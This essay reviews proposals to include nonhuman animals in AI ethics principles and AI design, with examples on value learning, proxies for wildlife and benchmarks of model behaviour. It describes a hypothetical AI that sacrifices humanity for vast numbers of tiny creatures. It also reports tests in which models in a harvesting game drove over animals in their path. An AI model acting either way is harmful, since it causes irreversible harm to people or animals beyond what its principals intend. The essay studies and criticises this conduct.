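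Owe and Baum make a better suggestion in their sustainability paper, which is to take more time. Ideally, people would design advanced AI slowly and carefully, but delay also postpones any help it could give against pandemics or global warming. They therefore propose tackling those threats by other means, including existing AI, "buying time" both to develop advanced AI safely and to reflect on what to do in space. Even a thousand years of reflection would use only a millionth of the billion years Earth has left.

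They acknowledge that there may not be that much time, because AI is advancing quickly and developers may be racing one another. They mention a proposal for a moderately powerful AI "nanny" to protect people while they think, and warn that a badly designed one could steer the world into catastrophe. A nanny would also need instructions about nonhumans. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to a United Nations figure that Sotala and Gloor cite, and a nanny that merely kept things as they were would let this continue.

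Waiting first and optimizing later is a consistent plan as long as people keep control. In the runaway scenario they lose control, so they would have to reflect before building the superintelligence, or build one that allowed them to change their minds.

### When nonhumans outweigh people

An AI that gave nonhumans a lot of weight could also be dangerous to humans, because it might act on calculations in which the world's insects together outweigh its people. Eckerström Liedholm borrows the phrase "tyranny of the tiny" for this danger. Such an AI might treat human extinction as minor collateral damage while improving the lives of copepods, tiny and extremely numerous marine crustaceans.

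A third invented future, added to A and B, shows how this could happen. In Future C, humans have died out, which counts as 0 for them, while immense numbers of small creatures flourish, for a total of +20,000. At a weight of 1/90, C scores about 222 and B only about 96. The AI picks A at weights below 1/204 and C at weights above it, so no weight leads it to choose B, the only one of the three in which both groups do well.

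A designer who wanted B would need something besides a weight, such as a rule that the AI must not kill people for the benefit of others. Baum and Owe could accept such a rule and still hold that nonhumans have intrinsic value, but they would have to give up, or at least restrict, the goal of optimizing total value.

Moret would like a superintelligence to do what all sentient beings would want if they could think about it under ideal conditions, but sees practical reasons why it might be better not to try. An AI that narrowly missed this goal could do more harm than one with a less generous goal. For instance, it might create huge numbers of digital minds because it valued them, but fail to detect that they were suffering. Pushing the proposal on decision-makers who strongly preferred a human-centred AI could also provoke a backlash that left nonhumans worse off.

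Eckerström Liedholm has a similar worry about his fellow advocates for animals. He suspects that an AI that simply obeys its creators would be easier to build than one with ideal values, and more likely to turn out well for humans, so people who push for ideal values could do more harm than good. He wants developers to make sure that an AI doesn't ignore animals entirely, but not to build a strong utilitarian commitment to animal welfare into its ultimate goals. His position is closer to what Baum and Owe ask for in their two pages than to the optimizing they recommend elsewhere.

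## Putting nonhuman interests into principles, rules and AI systems

Baum and Owe ask philosophers to write nonhumans into the principles of AI ethics, and computer scientists to build nonhuman interests into AI systems. The first task is much easier because it takes only a sentence. They propose that the "main objective" of developing and using AI "must be to enhance the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life" and of the natural environment, now and in the future.

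The nearest existing principle is in the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI, which the Université de Montréal developed in 2017 after consulting citizens. Under the Declaration, AI "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". In her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Owe calls Baum and Owe's newer sentence stronger, and it mostly is. An AI system that has no effect on animals permits their well-being to grow but doesn't enhance it. The Declaration's principle also covers only beings that can feel, whereas Baum and Owe include the natural environment.

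Their sentence may be too strong to use, though. As a rule for individual systems, nearly all software would violate it, including a program whose main objective is to transcribe court hearings. It is more reasonable as an aim for the whole field, but then a programmer has nothing to check. The Montréal wording is easier to apply, and it goes further in two respects. Coghlan and colleagues quote an explanatory passage under which people may pursue their preferences as long as they "do not cause harm to other sentient beings". Taken literally, this rules out software for running a slaughterhouse. The term "sentient beings" also clearly includes a brain emulation that can feel pain, which "sentient life" includes only if a program can be alive.

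More practically, Owe also suggests in her summary that people deciding whether to build or use an AI system should consider the harm it would do to nonhumans, for instance through its energy use, and give the system up if the harm is large enough. She doesn't say how large, but at least the question is about a particular system.

Changing a name is even easier than adding a principle. Baum and Owe call names like "AI for people" good and names like "AI for the world" better. Potential contributors do judge from a name what is on topic, and a fisheries biologist is more likely to answer a call for papers on "AI for the world". But readers also infer from "for people" whom AI should not serve. *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It*, an article by the Consumers' Association of Penang that draws partly on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, calls for a "kill switch" and insists that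 AI must never escape human control. It is concerned with machines and the companies that build them, and "humanity" is a good word for rallying people against both. "AI for the universe" suits that purpose poorly, and someone afraid of losing control to machines might even take it for the other side's slogan.

### Guidelines, the EU code and company documents

Few guidelines have taken up the idea. According to Coghlan and colleagues, the G20, Microsoft and Google guidelines don't mention animals. The OECD's principles refer to "people and planet" and the Australian government's refer to environmental wellbeing, but a company could respect both without considering any individual animal. UNESCO mentions animal welfare in the preamble to its recommendation, and IEEE mentions animals in the introduction to its guidelines but not in its list of principles.

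The European Union has been inconsistent about including animals in its AI rules and guidelines. Its 2019 ethics guidelines asked developers to consider risks "to the environment or to animals". The AI Act of 2024 includes environmental protection among its objectives but leaves animals out. In 2025, experts working under the European Commission produced a voluntary Code of Practice to help makers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act. They gave "non-human welfare" as an example of a systemic risk that companies should look for in their risk assessments. Coghlan and colleagues say this mention followed representations on behalf of animals, and describe it as very brief and somewhat tacit.

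A company could probably address the code's request in a paragraph. But unlike a change of name, the code asks specific companies to do something specific, and a company that takes the request seriously will need a way to measure how its models affect animals.

Companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it is uncertain whether Claude has well-being, but that if Claude does have something like satisfaction or discomfort, "these experiences matter to us" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A leading developer has therefore stated publicly that a nonhuman, in this case its own product, might matter for its own sake.

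The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". This is the kind of human-only wording Baum and Owe object to, but changing "humanity" to "the world" might have little effect on how OpenAI's models behave. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The models are supposed to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and to use the mission only to help resolve ambiguities in those instructions. With the new wording, a model would presumably still give a steak recipe to a user who asked for one.

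### Learning values by watching people

Baum and Owe's technical proposal starts from a doubt about Russell's approach, in which a machine learns what people want largely from what they do. For example, a shopping assistant has to estimate how much its owner, Maria, cares about hens. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: either she gives hens no value, or free-range eggs are worth $3 more to her than eggs from caged hens. Caged eggs cost $3 a box and free-range eggs cost $5. Maria buys the caged eggs.

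People sometimes choose things they don't prefer, so the program is built on the assumption that they usually, but not always, pick the better option. In a common formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the difference in value. If Maria gives hens no value, the caged eggs were better by $2, and she had an 88 per cent chance of buying them. If she values free-range eggs at $3 extra, the caged eggs were worse by $1, and the chance was 27 per cent. Her purchase raises the probability that she gives hens no value from 50 per cent to 77 per cent. Buying a second box of caged eggs raises it to 91 per cent.

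The program may be wrong about what Maria values, since she might be short of money or might have believed a picture of a meadow on the box. Baum and Owe cite the economist Amartya Sen on the limits of behaviour as evidence of what people value. Their larger objection is that the program learns only about Maria. The hens count only as something she may or may not pay for, and people who will live in 2150 don't count at all, because nobody can observe what they buy.

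Hens make choices of their own, and a program could observe those instead. Giersberg suggests letting animals try a technology, such as a sensor-controlled feeder, and taking their responses into account, though she says behavioural biologists would have to interpret them. This seems feasible for a feeder, but it would be much harder to learn from a hen's behaviour how she would view a decision about next year, such as whether to replace her flock.

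A defender of Russell can reply that human preferences already include concern for animals. Many people hate cruelty, so a machine that satisfies human preferences will protect animals as far as people want it to, without needing a theory of what hens feel or overruling the public. This is a good reply to the worry that a human-centred AI would ignore animals completely. But how much protection people seem to want depends on how their preferences are measured. Maria, who buys caged eggs, might say in a survey that hens matter a great deal. And even if people wanted hens to be very well protected, that protection would still depend on human opinion, which Baum and Owe reject when they say that animals matter for their own sake.

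### Who counts, and how

The scheme they mention as an alternative comes from Baum's earlier paper, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which examines proposals for AI that acts on the combined values of society. In one, a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. In another, an AI would pick up ethics from those around it, somewhat as children do. Baum argues that designers cannot avoid imposing their own values on everyone else, even with proposals like these that seem to avoid it, because they must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

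They can't leave these decisions to the process, because someone has to set the process up. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum's example for animals is a robot that manages livestock. If it learned only from farm managers, it might treat animals worse than farmhands do, because it would lack their sympathy. If it also learned from the livestock, it might find gentler methods that cost the farmer nothing, or it might conclude that the animals should go free.

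Even people's values are difficult to measure. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The yearly rates at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6 per cent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. An AI that had to look after future generations would act very differently depending on which study its designers used.

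Combining individuals' values can go wrong even when those values are clear. If three voters rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option wins overall. Giving every individual one vote makes little sense if bacteria have standing. Giving simpler minds a smaller vote would help humans against bacteria but not against a superintelligence.

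For beings that cannot vote or answer questions, Baum suggests a proxy, who tries to describe the views they would have if someone could ask them. This is a strange thing to ask about a frog, because a frog that could answer would be very unusual, and we might learn little about other frogs from its opinions. Most proxies would probably ask what is good for frogs instead. That is a better question, but answering it requires a theory of what a good life for a frog is, and someone has to choose the theory. Baum concludes that it often makes little difference whether designers use social choice or program in a moral view.

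### A proxy for a meadow

Suppose a town council uses an AI system to choose between three plans for a wet meadow. Residents and a proxy for wildlife score each plan from 0 to 100. The system gives the residents two thirds of the weight and the proxy one third, then picks the plan with the highest average. The two candidates for proxy are an ecologist who wants rare birds to return and an animal welfare scientist who believes that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life.

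| Plan | Residents | Ecologist | Welfare scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses on the whole meadow | 80 | 5 | 50 |
| Houses on part, wetland on the rest | 65 | 55 | 40 |
| Wetland on the whole meadow | 40 | 90 | 20 |

With the ecologist as proxy, the mixed plan wins with 62 points, against 57 for the wetland and 55 for the houses. With the welfare scientist, the houses win easily with 70, so the frogs' representative has in effect chosen an outcome with fewer frogs. Whoever appoints the proxy can therefore decide the outcome, and both candidates are qualified. Giersberg's list of people who could represent animals includes welfare scientists, biologists, vets and ethicists, and she would like them to work together. These two might still not agree after years of working together, because they disagree about what matters and not only about frogs. If the council averaged their scores, it would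 build the houses, but it would be combining moral theories while appearing to consult wildlife. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik try to separate these two kinds of aggregation, which they call moral and social.

The proxy can also be mistaken about the facts. The ecologist's score of 55 for the mixed plan assumes that birds will nest near the new houses. If the residents' dogs scare them away and the true score is 25, the plan's average falls to 52 and the council should have chosen the wetland. Residents who had misjudged a plan would complain, but the only sign of the ecologist's mistake would be the missing birds.

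The outcome also depends on how much weight the proxy gets. With the ecologist's scores, the houses win if wildlife gets less than about 23 per cent of the weight, and the full wetland wins if it gets more than about 42 per cent. If each frog counted as much as each person, the frogs' interests would decide the outcome. Wildlife could instead get a fixed share however many frogs there are, much as every US state gets two Senate seats whatever its population, but shares of a fifth, a third and a half would each produce a different plan.

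People who understand the system can also exploit it. The ecologist could get the full wetland by scoring it 100 and everything else 0. Baum warns in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, that people might even change who is in the society whose values count. For example, a developer could drain the meadow before a head count.

Wildlife should still have a proxy despite these problems, because without one the council would choose the houses. The problems do give the council a reason to publish the proxy's scores and assumptions, so that people who know the meadow can challenge them.

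### How AI systems treat animals now

In 2022, Baum and Owe called it an "underexplored possibility" that machine learning systems could pick up human biases against nonhumans. *Speciesist bias in AI*, published the same year, provided early evidence. (Speciesism is discrimination on the basis of species.) Popular collections of training images showed pigs and hens mostly outdoors, although most pigs and hens live in factory farms. Four of the five image classifiers tested were much worse at recognizing the animals indoors, with differences in accuracy of 21 to 46 per cent. In answers from the language model GPT-3, dogs were good for "companionship, hunting, herding, protection" and pigs for "pork, bacon, ham, sausages". Delphi, a language model trained on moral judgements, rated killing a pig on the street as cruel and killing one after a miserable life in a factory farm as okay.

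The image classifiers were wrong about where pigs live, an error anyone would want to correct. GPT-3, however, accurately described what people use pigs for, and its prompt had already given "meat" as one of the things sheep are good for. Calling its answer a bias requires accepting that people treat pigs unjustly.

Later tests raise the same difficulty. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, showed 17 language models 1,003 statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. To score perfectly on the second question, a model would have to condemn every statement, but a reader who sees nothing wrong with leather may think 34 per cent is too high. The differences between uses of animals are more informative. The models condemned statements about fur 49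 per cent of the time and statements about meat 28 per cent of the time, a gap that fits Western custom better than it fits any difference in what the animals suffer.

Seven models also took tests designed for people. They nearly always chose to save one human from a sinking boat over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities and there was medicine for only one, every model was neutral, while people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models favoured it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend more on mental capacity than on species.

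A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it will do when given a task. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools for booking holiday activities. In one of the 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would avoid harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the two worst models 19 per cent.

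The designers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a human travel agent might well have booked it too. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score reflects both disregard for animals and attention to the customer. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the models' instructions described the travel company as one that favours what is good for people, animals and places. The models also did better where the cruelty was well known, avoiding a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time.

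In another test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models directed tractors harvesting corn. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually for two units of fuel. The tractors had fuel to spare. One version of the instructions told the models that their team's score depended partly on their morality, without defining the word. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 per cent of the animals it met when given this version, and all of them otherwise. Five other models that reason before answering showed similar, mostly very large, differences. Two older or smaller models killed nearly every animal either way. All nine avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were able to use the controls.

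The models were evidently able to include animals in "morality" but mostly did so only when someone brought morality up. Even then the effect was fragile. Claude Sonnet 5 killed about 18 per cent of the animals when its instructions included four lines about how the tractor worked, and about 3 per cent without those lines. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps because they treated the farmed animals as property. This was only a game, and some models described it as one, but a real farm robot's instructions would contain much more about machinery and probably less about morality.

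Developers could therefore try to train concern for animals into a model instead of asking for it each time. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) did this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI to be kinder to animals, and they helped run the travel and tractor tests. They measured the results with ANIMA (originally the Animal Harm Benchmark), a set of 26 questions on animal welfare whose answers another language model grades. A version trained on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI with compassion scored 77 per cent, while one trained on a similar number of sample conversations about animals scored 40 per cent. The documents contained far more text, so the difference in format may not explain the gap.

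Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both versions to follow instructions, using ordinary examples that contained nothing about animals. After 5,000 examples, the first version's score had fallen to 52 per cent and the second's had risen to 52 per cent. The rise is odd, since this training taught the second version nothing more about animals, and it suggests that ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. The fall is a more practical problem for a developer who wants to follow Baum and Owe's advice, because instruction training normally comes after this kind of document training.
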